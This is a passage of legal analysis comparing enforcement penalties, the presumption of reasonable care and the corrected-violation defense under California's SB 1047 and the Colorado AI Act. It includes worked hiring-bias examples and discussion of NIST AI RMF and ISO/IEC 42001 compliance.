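The attorney general would not have needed evidence of harm to seek penalties from computing cluster operators and auditors. An operator that failed to check a customer's identity could have owed up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations, which it would have reached only on the 101st. These sums are modest for a company with enough computers to train a covered model, but the fixed amounts would still have made a small procedural failure worth correcting.

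SB 1047's auditor penalties contained drafting errors. One clause penalized auditors for violating paragraph (6), which required the developer to publish the audit report, but the ban on auditors knowingly misrepresenting material facts was in paragraph (7). The mistake probably would not have protected a dishonest auditor, because another clause covered intentional or reckless violations of the other audit provisions. The bill also tied its $50,000 figure to "a first violation of Section 22604", which regulated only computing clusters. A court would probably have applied the same amount to auditors, since the sentence was clearly intended to penalize them too.

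For retaliation against whistleblowers, SB 1047 used the penalty in California's Labor Code. That penalty also did not depend on physical harm or a threat to public safety.

#### Contracts and corporate structures

SB 1047's ban on waiving or shifting liability would have stopped a developer from using its terms of service to make a hospital or software company pay the developer's penalties. The developer could apparently still have bought insurance, because the ban covered shifts of liability in exchange for access to the developer's products, and an insurer accepts liability in exchange for a premium.

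SB 1047 also addressed companies that might train a model through a subsidiary with few assets. The rule would have applied if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably designed their structure to limit or avoid liability, and that structure would have prevented the state from recovering what it was owed. A court would then have had to ignore the corporate separation, as far as other law allowed, and hold the companies jointly liable. An ordinary subsidiary, set up for tax or management reasons and with enough money to pay, would not have triggered the rule.

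### How Colorado would have counted violations

Violations of the Colorado AI Act counted as deceptive trade practices, so the Colorado Consumer Protection Act set the penalties. That act's penalty section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, allows up to $20,000 for each violation and up to $50,000 if the victim is elderly. Violations are counted separately "with respect to each consumer or transaction involved".

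Colorado's courts interpreted those words in a case about a department store, May D&F, that advertised discounts from inflated "original" prices. In *State Ex Rel. Woodard v. May Dept. Stores Co* (1992), the state argued that 500,000 newspapers carrying a misleading advertisement meant 500,000 violations. The Colorado Court of Appeals rejected that count and treated one advertisement in one media outlet on one day as a single transaction. It separately counted each consumer who saw the misleading information and then bought something or otherwise acted on it. A person who received the newspaper but ignored the advertisement was not "involved". The Colorado Supreme Court upheld this interpretation in *May Dept. Stores Co. v. State ex rel. Woodard* (1993).

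No court has decided who is "involved" when software rejects a job application. If the Denver employer's software scored 4,000 people in a year and rejected 500 applicants over 50, the maximum penalty would depend heavily on how many of those people a court counted as involved.

| Method of counting | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One violation by the employer | 1 × $20,000 | $20,000 |
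| Each rejected applicant over 50 | 500 × $20,000 | $10 million |
| The same 500, if 100 qualify as elderly | 400 × $20,000 + 100 × $50,000 | $13 million |
| Everyone the software scored | 4,000 × $20,000 | $80 million |

The number of violations probably depends on which duty the employer broke. If it failed to take reasonable care against age discrimination, the 500 rejected older applicants are the natural group to count. The employer would argue that a fair scoring system would also have rejected many of them. The Court of Appeals weakened that argument when it held in the department store case that the state does not have to prove actual injury. If the employer failed to tell applicants that it was using the software, everyone it scored was involved. A late notice to the attorney general affects no particular applicant, so a single violation seems more plausible.

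By these counts, the maximum penalty for leaving out a notice could be eight times the maximum for the discrimination, because more people were entitled to the notice than were discriminated against.

A case against CollegeAmerica, a for-profit college, shows how quickly penalties can add up. The attorney general accused it of misleading students about graduates' earnings, among other things. The Denver District Court (2020) found that 10,879 people had enrolled since 2006 and that the college had used essentially the same scripted admissions process throughout. At the old maximum of $2,000 per student, the penalty for the earnings claims alone would have been $21,758,000, but a cap then in force limited it to $500,000. The court imposed the $500,000 maximum for each of six groups of violations, for a total of $3 million.

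For some other claims, the court counted far fewer consumers. It identified only two students who had enrolled because the college falsely advertised training for emergency medical technicians. It still reached the cap by counting each day the college's catalogs and other materials carried the false claim, and three years of catalogs added up to 1,095 violations. A similar daily count might have applied to a deployer that posted a false statement about its AI systems on its website. At $20,000 a day, the maximum penalty for a year would be $7.3 million.

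A 2019 law removed the cap and raised the usual maximum penalty from $2,000 to $20,000, according to the Colorado Attorney General. At the new rate, penalties for the 10,879 enrollments could total up to about $218 million.

### What Colorado's formula would have deterred

Colorado's attorney general could have won a penalty with less proof of harm than SB 1047 required. The Denver District Court restated in the CollegeAmerica case that the state can win a civil penalty without showing that a violation caused anyone actual injury. Since the 2019 amendment, the state also hasn't had to show that a practice significantly affected the public, as the Colorado Court of Appeals explained in *Colorado v Center for Excellence* (2025). A violation affecting a single Colorado applicant could therefore have been enough for a case.

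Counting violations by the number of people affected gives large companies good reason to fix an automated system early, because each new decision can raise the maximum penalty. It gives much less reason to fix a system that affects few people. A landlord who wrongly rejected one tenant would usually have faced a maximum of $20,000, which might not have justified a lawsuit by an office with no extra staff for AI cases. A refused operation and a slightly worse loan also each count as one violation when the maximum is calculated, although the judge can set a different amount for each.

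Actual penalties can be far below the maximum. In the department store case, the Colorado Court of Appeals told judges to consider the defendant's good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the defendant's ability to pay, and the need to take away the benefits of the violation. It also allowed the trial judge to give the store credit for its refund policy and for hiring someone to monitor its advertising. The Denver employer could have used its risk program and attempted correction to argue for a lower penalty. Those efforts might have saved it most of a $10 million penalty, even if poor records had prevented it from using the defense for corrected violations.

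Colorado's penalties go to the state's general fund, so a large award would not automatically have paid for more enforcement. SB 1047 would have put California's penalties in the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund.

The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction and for orders to compensate people or return a company's unjust gains. Such orders can be detailed. In the CollegeAmerica case, the Denver District Court required the college to record its admissions interviews on video, give applicants at least 48 hours before enrolling them, and disclose its graduates' median wages. A judge might have ordered the employer in the Denver example to stop using the scores and have a person reconsider the rejected applications. Each breach of an injunction could cost up to $10,000, which is less than the maximum for breaking the underlying law.

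The Colorado AI Act had no equivalent of SB 1047's rule on evasive corporate structures, but existing law could have made some of the same people liable. In the CollegeAmerica case, the court held two executives personally liable because they directed and participated in the unlawful conduct. It also held one executive's living trust liable after finding that he used it as an instrument of his own business.

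A company might still have taken the threat less seriously because enforcement can take years. The attorney general sued CollegeAmerica in late 2014, the trial began in 2017, and the judge ordered the penalties in 2020. The Colorado Court of Appeals upheld the judgments on December 24, 2025, after all the college's campuses had closed.

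## Colorado's two protections: a presumption of reasonable care and a defense for corrected violations

A Colorado company facing such penalties could have relied on the Colorado AI Act's presumption of reasonable care or on its affirmative defense for corrected violations.

Summaries of the act often conflate the two protections. The trade publication Legal Dive reported that a company following the NIST AI RMF could benefit from the presumption. *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act Sets the Standard for AI Governance*, a post on the legal blog The Race to the Bottom, likewise concludes that a company establishes the presumption by complying with a recognized framework.

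The act contained no such rule. A company earned the presumption by complying with the section of the act that applied to it and with any rules the attorney general had written. Compliance with a recognized framework was instead a condition of the affirmative defense. The Race to the Bottom cites *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief by Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, but the brief ties the presumption to the statutory duties and the rules. An article in the National Law Review correctly describes the two roles of NIST's framework, which were to help define a reasonable risk management policy and to help a company establish the defense.

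A company that followed the NIST framework closely could still have lost the presumption of reasonable care, and possibly the case, because it never posted a required statement on its website.

### How a company earned the presumption

In a suit by the attorney general, the court had to presume that a developer had used reasonable care if the developer had complied with section 6-1-1702 and any additional requirements in the attorney general's rules. Section 6-1-1703 contained almost the same sentence for deployers.

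A developer therefore had to give deployers the required documentation, including enough information to complete their impact assessments. It also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of discrimination, and report discrimination it learned about. Section 1702 did not mention NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 or require developers to run a risk management program, so the common summary is wrong for developers.

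A deployer had more duties. Besides those described earlier, such as impact assessments and the annual review, it had to post a statement on its website about the high-risk systems it used, how it managed their risks, and what information it collected. To meet the impact assessment duty, it could use an assessment it had completed under another law, if that assessment was reasonably similar in scope and effect.

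Neither list included section 1704, which required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious. A company that failed to label its chatbot would have violated the act but would not have lost the presumption of reasonable care.

The act made no allowance for small mistakes. If the Denver employer had sent 3,999 of its 4,000 notices, the attorney general could have argued that it had not "complied with this section". A court would probably have overlooked one missing notice that had nothing to do with the alleged discrimination, but the act did not specify how many missing notices would amount to noncompliance.

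#### Where the NIST framework came in

NIST's framework was relevant to the presumption only through the deployer's risk program, which had to be "reasonable considering" several factors. One was the guidance in the latest version of the NIST AI RMF, in ISO/IEC 42001, in another recognized framework at least as strict as the act, or in any framework the attorney general might designate. The others were the deployer's size and complexity, the nature and scope of its AI systems, and the sensitivity and volume of the data they processed.

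Because the act used the word "considering," a court had to take the NIST framework into account but did not have to treat compliance with it as enough. A program that left out much of the framework might have been reasonable for a company with 60 employees and one tool for ranking applicants, while a national lender's program might have been unreasonable if it followed the framework only in outline.

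The act fell well short of a NIST safe harbor, and business groups drafted amendments in December 2024 that would have brought it closer to one. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of Commerce, would have presumed that a system conforming to NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework met the related requirements for deployers. It would also have replaced the presumption of reasonable care with a rule that a company complying with the section that applied to it "shall be deemed" to have used such care. The groups called this second change a clarification, but it would have turned a presumption that evidence could overcome into a conclusive rule.

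### Whether the presumption was circular

The presumption appeared circular. A deployer earned it by complying with section 1703, which began with the duty to use reasonable care. Read literally, the statute required a deployer to prove that it had used reasonable care before a court would presume that it had. Section 1702 created the same problem for developers.

A court would almost certainly have rejected this reading, because courts try not to interpret a provision so that it has no effect. More sensibly, "this section" meant the specific duties listed after the general one. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary supports this interpretation, since it bases the presumption on compliance with "specified provisions" and gives the developer's disclosures to deployers as an example. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado’s Anti-Discrimination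 in AI Act* (2024), a paper from the attorney general's office, also supports it. For deployers, the paper lists the risk program, impact assessments, disclosures and appeals, but not the general duty of care. Neither document would have bound a court.

Even on this reading, the presumption was somewhat circular, because the risk program had to be reasonable. To decide whether the presumption applied, a court would have had to examine much of the same conduct it would examine to decide whether the deployer had used reasonable care. A company with an obviously good program could have earned the presumption easily but would have been the least likely to need it.

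The annual review raised a similar difficulty, because a deployer had to review each system "to ensure that" it "is not causing algorithmic discrimination". If those words required the system to be free of discrimination, every deployer whose system discriminated would have broken the duty and lost the presumption, making the presumption useless in the cases it was written for. More plausibly, the words described the purpose of the review, and a deployer that conducted a genuine review complied even if it found discrimination. The duty to report discrimination within 90 days fits that interpretation, because it implies that deployers who follow the act will sometimes find discrimination.

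### What the presumption was worth

The company had to prove that it had met the specific duties, and the attorney general could dispute that proof, perhaps by showing that an impact assessment left out a known risk. The attorney general could also offer evidence that the company had been careless. That evidence would remove the presumption but would not shift the burden of proof.

The act required developers to tell deployers about foreseeable risks of discrimination, and these disclosures might have provided evidence of carelessness. If a developer warned that a tool might disadvantage older applicants and the employer never tested for that, the attorney general could have used the warning against the employer. A series of successful appeals by rejected older applicants would also have weakened the employer's case.

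The act gave companies little guidance on which tests to use. Rice and colleagues contrast it with New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates specific auditing practices. They note that Colorado's approach avoided untested or unsuitable measures, but that some advocates thought it gave companies too much freedom to declare their own systems fair. That freedom would also have been a risk for companies in court, because the act did not define an adequate test, so a completed assessment could not settle whether a company had tested enough.

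The presumption also covered only the duty of reasonable care, so it would not have helped a company accused of skipping an impact assessment or failing to send notices. Those violations are often the easiest to prove, and a company that committed either one would have lost the presumption as well.

The presumption added little legally but was probably more useful in practice. It gave companies a list of things to do, and an attorney general's office with no additional staff for AI cases would have had good reason to start with companies that had not done them.

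### The defense for corrected violations

The affirmative defense in section 6-1-1706(3) was broader than the presumption of reasonable care because it applied to any violation of the act, including a missed notice. Its conditions were also harder to meet.

#### Discovering and curing the violation

To qualify for the defense, a company had to discover the violation through adversarial testing, an internal review, or feedback it had encouraged from "deployers or users". A company that learned of a problem from a newspaper or the attorney general would not have qualified. Some private warnings might not have counted either, because a rejected job applicant is not obviously a user of the software, and neither is its developer. In the earlier example, the attorney general could have argued that the Denver employer learned of the problem from the software company's March email, not from its own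 review. The employer would have needed records showing what the review added.

The act did not define "cure" or set a deadline for it. Stopping the use of a biased tool prevents further harm, but people it has already rejected may still have lost a job or a home. The attorney general could have argued that a company had to reconsider those decisions too. The company could have replied that the act required it to cure only the violation, meaning its lack of care, and not every consequence. A court might well have expected some effort to reconsider past decisions, at least where that was still possible.

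Legal Dive inaccurately described the defense as available to a company that discloses the problem and tries to improve its compliance. Trying to improve was not enough, and the defense did not require disclosure, although a deployer that discovered discrimination had a separate duty to report it.

#### "And" instead of "or"

To use the defense, a company had to comply with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognized framework at least as strict as the act, or with a framework that the attorney general had designated. A deployer's risk program, by contrast, had to be reasonable considering the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another framework.

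Under a literal reading of the first option, a company that followed only the NIST framework would not have qualified. It could have argued that the framework was "another" recognized one under the second option, but "another" naturally means one other than the two standards named in the first. The company would also have had to show that the NIST framework was at least as strict as the act, which the first option did not require.

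The "and" might have been a drafting mistake. The attorney general's office described the defense in its 2024 paper without mentioning ISO/IEC 42001, and *Colorado AI Act Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024) also summarized the first option as NIST alone. But a stricter requirement for the defense would make sense, because the defense excused a company that had broken the law, while the program clause described how a company should manage risk in general. A court would probably have applied the text as written, and a cautious company would have followed both standards.

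The act referred to the "latest version" of the NIST framework, so a new version could have changed what Colorado companies needed to do without any action by the state legislature. What counts as complying with a voluntary framework is a separate problem.

#### Who had to be convinced

Section 1706(4) placed the burden of proof on the company, requiring it to demonstrate the elements of the defense "to the attorney general". The final decision would almost certainly have belonged to the court, because the act also said the defense applied "in any action commenced by the attorney general". Read literally, however, the first phrase let the attorney general decide whether a defense against the state's own lawsuit succeeded. This odd wording may have encouraged companies to present their evidence before a lawsuit began, in the hope of avoiding one.

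A company that succeeded with this defense would have escaped the penalties described earlier. The act classed violations as unfair trade practices "except as provided in" the subsection containing the defense. A violation covered by the defense was therefore exempt, and the attorney general would have had no basis for seeking penalties for it under the Consumer Protection Act.

Rachel See and Annette Tyman of the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, quoted in Legal Dive, thought the presumption and the defense together created "strong incentives" for employers to look for problems and fix them. That is plausible for a large employer that already followed both standards. An employer that followed neither would have had much less reason to look, because if it found discrimination, it would have had to report itself within 90 days and could not have used the defense afterward. The business groups wanted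 to delete the reporting duty for deployers, arguing that making a company report its own discrimination might be legally problematic.

### What the attorney general could change by rule

The attorney general could have resolved many of these uncertainties. Section 1707 allowed, but did not require, the office to write rules on developers' documentation, notices, risk programs, impact assessments, the presumption and the defense.

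The attorney general could have used this power to help companies by defining "cure", or by designating the NIST framework on its own as sufficient for the defense, which would have removed the problem with "and". But because the presumption depended on compliance with "any additional requirements" in the rules, the attorney general could also have made the presumption harder to get, for example by requiring a particular test for bias.

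The Colorado Department of Law began asking for public comments in September 2024. It asked what additional steps should entitle a company to the presumption, which parts of the defense needed clarification, whether it should designate frameworks other than NIST's, and which measures would be least practical for new companies. Rice and colleagues thought the power to choose frameworks might give Colorado's attorney general a leading national role in setting standards for AI governance.

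The business groups wanted to limit the rules to implementing the act, "but not adding to" its requirements. They argued that an open-ended power to add duties would violate Colorado's nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power the legislature can give to other officials. The argument was stronger against new duties than against rules that explained existing terms, and no court ruled on it.

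The legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189 before the attorney general had completed rules under it. The replacement removed both the presumption and the defense and introduced a 60-day cure period, as Rice (2026) explains in *SB 189*. The draft rules that the attorney general's office filed on August 11, 2026 implement SB 26-189 and a separate law on chatbots, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

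Without rules, companies could still have used both protections under the statutory text alone, but the defense would have been harder to plan for. The act let companies rely on other recognized frameworks and allowed the attorney general to create a process for recognizing them. Until that process existed, a company that had chosen a different framework could not have known whether the attorney general would accept it.

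### An annual review that finds bias

Suppose the Colorado AI Act had taken effect and nobody had warned the Denver employer about its hiring software. The software scored 4,000 applicants in a year, 1,000 of them over 50. In October, the employer's annual review compared the results by age and found that the software had rejected 50 percent of the older applicants but only 25 percent of younger applicants with similar records.

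The employer stopped using the scores that week. Its staff reread the 500 applications and invited the strongest candidates to interviews. In December, within the 90-day limit, the employer notified the attorney general. The attorney general sued, arguing that a careful employer would have compared rejection rates before relying on the software rather than a year later.

#### The question of care

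The employer relies first on the presumption of reasonable care. It produces its risk program, impact assessment, notices and website statement, along with records of appeals, the October review and the December report. If the court reads the duty to review in the more plausible way, the review does not count against the employer simply because it found discrimination.

The attorney general could reply that the presumption never applied, because a risk program for 4,000 applicants was not reasonable without a test by age before launch. The attorney general could also reply that the missing test was careless even if the program as a whole was reasonable. Both replies rely on the missing test, but the employer has to prove that its program qualified for the presumption, while the attorney general has to prove that the employer was careless.

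If the evidence about the program is evenly balanced, the employer loses the presumption, but the attorney general still has to prove a violation. The employer might win by showing that the developer had tested the software by age, found no problem and shared the results, and that the employer's own data showed little sign of one. Its position would be much weaker if the developer's documentation had recommended an age test that the employer never ran.

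#### The correction

If the court finds that the employer should have tested earlier, the employer can still raise the defense. It found the problem through an internal review, and nothing in the act suggests that a legally required review should count for less than a voluntary one. It stopped using the scores and reconsidered the rejected applicants, although some had taken other jobs and some positions were no longer open. A court would probably accept this part of the defense if it required the employer only to correct its practices and make a serious effort to help the people affected, but would reject the defense if it required the employer to undo all the harm.

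The employer also had to show that it otherwise complied with both NIST and ISO/IEC 42001. "Otherwise" presumably excused the one failure that the employer had corrected, since a company that broke the act through poor testing could hardly have followed every recommendation on testing. The defense therefore suited a company with a good risk program that had missed something. If the court found the whole program inadequate, the employer would struggle to prove that it had complied with frameworks about managing risk.

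Small changes to the facts would have affected the two protections differently:

| Change to the example | Presumption of reasonable care | Defense for corrected violations |
|---|---|---|
| The employer followed NIST but not ISO/IEC 42001 | Still available if the program was reasonable | Probably unavailable |
| A newspaper discovered the bias before the review | Still available, but the article might point to evidence of carelessness | Probably unavailable |
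| The employer never notified the attorney general | Lost | Still available for the lack of care, but the missing notice was a separate violation |
| The employer kept using the scores until January | Easy to rebut for decisions made after the review | Much weaker, especially for applicants rejected after October |

#### Claims by the rejected applicants

Even if the employer had completely defeated the attorney general's case, the 500 applicants could still have sued it for age discrimination, because neither protection applied in private suits. The employer's prompt correction might have reduced some applicants' losses, but it would not by itself have defeated their claims, and the October comparison could have been their best evidence.

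The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of a system solely for self-testing to find or prevent discrimination. An employer could run old applications through the software to check for bias without committing a new violation, but the exclusion did not cover real decisions that the test revealed to be biased.

### Deployers with fewer than 50 employees

Smaller deployers could have earned the presumption with much less work. Section 1703(6) excused a qualifying deployer from the risk program, impact assessments, website statement, and annual review. The deployer still had to use reasonable care, send consumers notices and explanations, offer appeals, and report any discrimination it discovered.

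The 50-employee limit was measured in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers counted as one. The deployer also had to avoid training the system on its own data, use it as the developer intended, and give consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had provided. These conditions applied the whole time the system was in use. A company that hired its fiftieth full-time employee would have lost the exemption, and the act gave it no extra time to create a risk program.

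One condition was badly drafted. It required a system that "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. Read literally, that excluded software that did not continue learning at all, which would have made little sense, since such software cannot learn from a deployer's data. The legislature probably meant that any continued learning could not use the deployer's data.

The exemption would have let some businesses earn the presumption of reasonable care without ever checking their software for bias. For example, a landlord with 12 employees that used software to screen tenants and met all the exemption's conditions could have earned the presumption just by sending notices, explaining rejections and handling appeals. The landlord would not have needed a risk program, so it would not have had to follow NIST's framework. The attorney general could still have rebutted the presumption,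 for instance with complaints that the landlord had ignored, but a landlord that never looked for discrimination would have produced little evidence of it.

The affirmative defense contained no similar concession, so a deployer of any size had to comply with a recognized framework to use it. Following both NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 might easily have cost the landlord more than $20,000, the usual maximum penalty for wrongly rejecting one tenant. In practice, small businesses would have had little access to the defense, which was the stronger protection, though they could easily have used the presumption.

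The exemption covered deployers only. A software company with five employees had the same duties as a large developer.

### Insurers and banks

The act treated qualifying insurers, banks and credit unions as fully compliant. This provision was the closest the act came to a true safe harbor, and it was unrelated to NIST.

Under the insurance provision, the AI act would have treated any insurer subject to the separate insurance law as fully compliant, even one that broke that law. An insurer that did so might still have faced action under the insurance rules.

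The provision also covered the developer of any AI system "used by an insurer". If the company behind the Denver employer's hiring software had also sold it to one insurer, then under a literal reading the company would have been in full compliance with the act, even for its sales to hundreds of other employers. The text did not limit the protection to the developer's work for insurers, though a court probably would have.

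Banks, credit unions, and their affiliates and subsidiaries faced a much harder test. Their regulators' AI rules had to be as strict as the act, require audits, and require the institution to mitigate any discrimination that its systems caused or might foreseeably cause.

This test depended on what a bank's regulators had published, so a bank could not have met it through good conduct alone. If the regulators had issued only general guidance on financial models, the bank would have had to persuade a court that the guidance was as strict as the Colorado act, which required notices, explanations and appeals. The business groups proposed extending the provision to banks' service providers, arguing that federal regulators and fair lending law already covered financial models. They also proposed exempting every lender subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which would have spared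 many lenders from showing that their regulators' rules were equivalent.

Companies might still have tried to claim a NIST safe harbor under section 1705(5), a separate exemption for AI systems that complied with standards "established by a federal agency", if those standards were at least as strict as the act. NIST is a federal agency, so a company could have argued that following its framework exempted a system from the entire act. The argument would probably have failed. The NIST framework is voluntary and does not require companies to offer consumers appeals or report discrimination to a state attorney general, so it is hard to call it as strict as the act. The argument would also have made the mentions of NIST in the act's rules for risk programs and the affirmative defense pointless.

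## What it would mean to comply with the NIST framework

To use Colorado's defense for corrected violations, a company had to show that it otherwise complied with the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a comparable framework. Proving compliance with the NIST framework would have been awkward, because NIST wrote it as a guide for organizations to adapt and set no pass-or-fail standard.

### What the framework contains

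In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide of a little over 40 pages for organizations of any size in any sector. It sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions, which it divides into categories and then into outcomes that an organization should aim for.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Outcomes |
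|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities, training and suppliers across the whole organization | 6 | 19 |
| Map | A particular system's purpose, setting and possible effects on people | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Testing the system and tracking its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks, including whether to use the system at all | 4 | 13 |

Most of the 72 outcomes are broad. Under Govern 2.3, for example, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, but the outcome doesn't specify which executives, which decisions or what records they should keep. A companion guide, the Playbook, suggests practical steps, but it is voluntary too.

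NIST lets organizations apply all the outcomes or select among them, and warns that the listed actions "do not constitute a checklist". It sets no level of acceptable risk, and advises organizations to define a reasonable level themselves where no law or industry guideline supplies one. Two employers with the same hiring software could therefore set different limits on the gap between older and younger applicants and both follow the framework.

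However, they could not use it to excuse illegal discrimination, because the framework's first outcome, Govern 1.1, is that the organization understands, manages and documents its legal obligations.

### The evidence for one outcome on bias

Measure 2.11 is the outcome closest to the Colorado act's purpose. It calls for an organization to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

The Denver employer's best evidence would have been a dated report of a test it ran before relying on the scores. The report would explain which past applications the employer put through the software, how it worked out the applicants' ages, and how often the software rejected each group. Other outcomes indicate what would make the report convincing:

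- Measure 2.1 calls for records of the test data, metrics and tools, so that someone else could check the work.
- Measure 2.3 calls for testing in conditions similar to actual use. A software company's test on applicants for programming jobs would be weak evidence for an employer that hires nurses.
- Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve outsiders, or internal experts who did not build the system.
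- Measure 3.3 calls for a way for affected people to report problems and appeal, so the employer could add its appeal records.

Following the framework does not guarantee a fair result. If the Denver employer had found in its annual review that the software rejected older applicants twice as often, documented the finding and kept using the software unchanged, it would still have achieved Measure 2.11, which requires only that bias be evaluated and the results documented. It would have fallen short under Manage, which calls for a response to high-priority risks, though NIST lists accepting a risk as one possible response. The documented finding would also have given the attorney general strong evidence against the employer.

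The choice of metric also affects how large a disparity appears. Suppose the software rejected 10 percent of older applicants and 5 percent of younger ones. Older applicants would be twice as likely to be rejected, but about 95 percent as likely to pass. An employer could report only the second comparison and call the difference small. NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and that people can oversimplify or game existing measures. It also cautions that reducing bias does not necessarily make a system fair. A tool might treat age groups equally and still be unusable for a blind applicant.

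### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to prove. The standard, published in December 2023, requires an organization to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct failures. An annex lists specific controls, and the organization must justify leaving any out. An outside certification body examines the records and interviews staff. Certificates usually last three years, with shorter audits in between.

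A certificate is good evidence that the organization had a working management system at the time of the audit, but poor evidence that a particular hiring tool treats people equally, because the standard sets no maximum difference between groups and the auditor does not normally rescore the job applications. The Denver employer could have had a certified process for assessing effects on applicants, followed it faithfully, and still missed the age bias because its staff checked only for race and sex bias.

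Certificates also have a defined scope. One that covered the employer's customer service chatbot would not have covered hiring. The software company's certificate would have covered its own management, not how the employer used the scores.

An employer with an ISO certificate of the right scope would have had strong, though not conclusive, evidence that it complied with the ISO standard for the purposes of Colorado's defense. It could not have obtained equivalent evidence for the NIST framework, because NIST does not certify organizations against it.

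### Proving compliance without a pass mark

A company might have argued that using any part of the NIST framework in good faith was enough, since NIST lets organizations choose among the outcomes. Under that reading, the condition would have required almost nothing. The attorney general might have argued that compliance required all 72 outcomes, but that contradicts NIST's instructions and would have made a discrimination case depend on irrelevant matters such as the environmental impact of training and managing AI models (Measure 2.12).

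A court would probably have taken a middle position and asked whether the company had seriously pursued the outcomes relevant to discrimination. The act's wording gave little support for this compromise, because it required the company to be "in compliance" without adding "reasonably" or "substantially".

A careful company could have improved its chances by using what NIST calls profiles. A current profile describes how an organization manages AI risk now, a target profile describes the outcomes it wants, and comparing the two shows the gaps. NIST gives a hiring profile as an example but prescribes no template. If the Denver employer had written down which outcomes it chose, why it left others out and how it closed the gaps, it could have shown the court a standard it had set for itself before anything went wrong. That record would have carried more weight than a consultant's report written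 after the lawsuit began.

A good reply to this line of criticism is that courts routinely judge conduct without a pass mark. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant was careful after hearing what others in the industry do, what published guidance recommends and what experts think of the defendant's choices.

Custom is only evidence, though, and following it is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs that had no working radios to receive weather warnings lost coal barges in a storm. Most other tugs at the time had no working radios either, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An employer that followed the NIST framework as loosely as its competitors did could have been held liable for the same reason.

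The reply works well for the risk program that Colorado required of deployers, because courts are used to judging what is reasonable. It works less well for the defense, where the employer had to prove compliance with a particular document. If two experts disagreed about whether the employer had done enough, and the court found them equally persuasive, the employer would have lost. Such disagreements are likely when a document sets no threshold for compliance.

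### A standard that Washington can rewrite

The Colorado act referred to the "latest version" of the framework, so any federal revision would have affected compliance there. NIST calls the framework a "living document" and planned to review it formally by 2028. It planned to number minor revisions 1.1, 1.2 and so on, and to change the first number only for major ones.

The White House called for changes to the framework ahead of that schedule. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In August 2026 the notice still described the revision as in progress.

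Several passages in version 1.0 are obvious candidates for removal. Govern 3 calls for organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risk, and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's context. A Colorado company that might have needed evidence on both points under version 1.0 might not need it after a revision.

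A change to Measure 2.11 would have mattered more, because if NIST dropped or weakened it, Colorado would have been rewarding companies for following a framework that had less to do with discrimination. The measure could well survive, since the instruction, as NIST reports it, does not mention bias or fairness in AI systems.

Even the framework's name could change. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST announced that it was updating its communications to match, and in November it issued a draft report on attacks on machine learning under an "SI" label (NIST, 2026). The risk framework kept its old name on NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency updated the day after the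 order. A court would almost certainly accept a renamed edition as the latest version, but it would find it harder to identify the latest version if NIST withdrew the framework and spread its contents over several new documents.

#### Whether a state may adopt future federal standards

A legislature that adopts future versions of a document along with the existing one lets someone else decide part of what state law will mean. Courts in several states have held that this unconstitutionally delegates lawmaking power, or have avoided the problem by applying the version that existed when the legislature voted. Colorado's constitution expressly allows the legislature to define taxable income by reference to future federal tax law, which suggests that its drafters did not assume the legislature already had that power.

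The act's defenders could reasonably have answered that NIST could not impose a duty on any Colorado company by itself. A Colorado court would have decided whether a risk program was reasonable, companies could have chosen another framework, and the state's attorney general could have designated others. The defense for corrected violations was more vulnerable to the objection because it depended directly on compliance with the federal text. It also depended on ISO/IEC 42001, which private standards bodies based in Switzerland can revise. No court ruled on the question.

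Colorado could have kept the law stable by naming version 1.0 of the NIST framework, but companies might eventually have had to follow a framework that NIST had abandoned.

### Ohio's cybersecurity defense

Ohio had already tried to reward companies for following voluntary standards. Since November 2, 2018, Ohio businesses have had an affirmative defense against tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful injury, such as negligence) alleging that their poor security led to a data breach. To qualify under Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1354.02 Safe harbor requirements* (2018), a business must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The business has to prove this defense in court, so it is not a safe harbor in the strict sense, despite the section's title.

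*Section 1354.03 Reasonable conformance* of the Ohio Revised Code lets a business use the current version of any listed framework, or a combination of them. The list includes NIST's cybersecurity framework and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of security standards. A business can get certified to the main standard in that family, so an Ohio company that wants an easier way to prove conformance can choose it. Companies would not have had that choice under Colorado's act, which joined its frameworks with "and".

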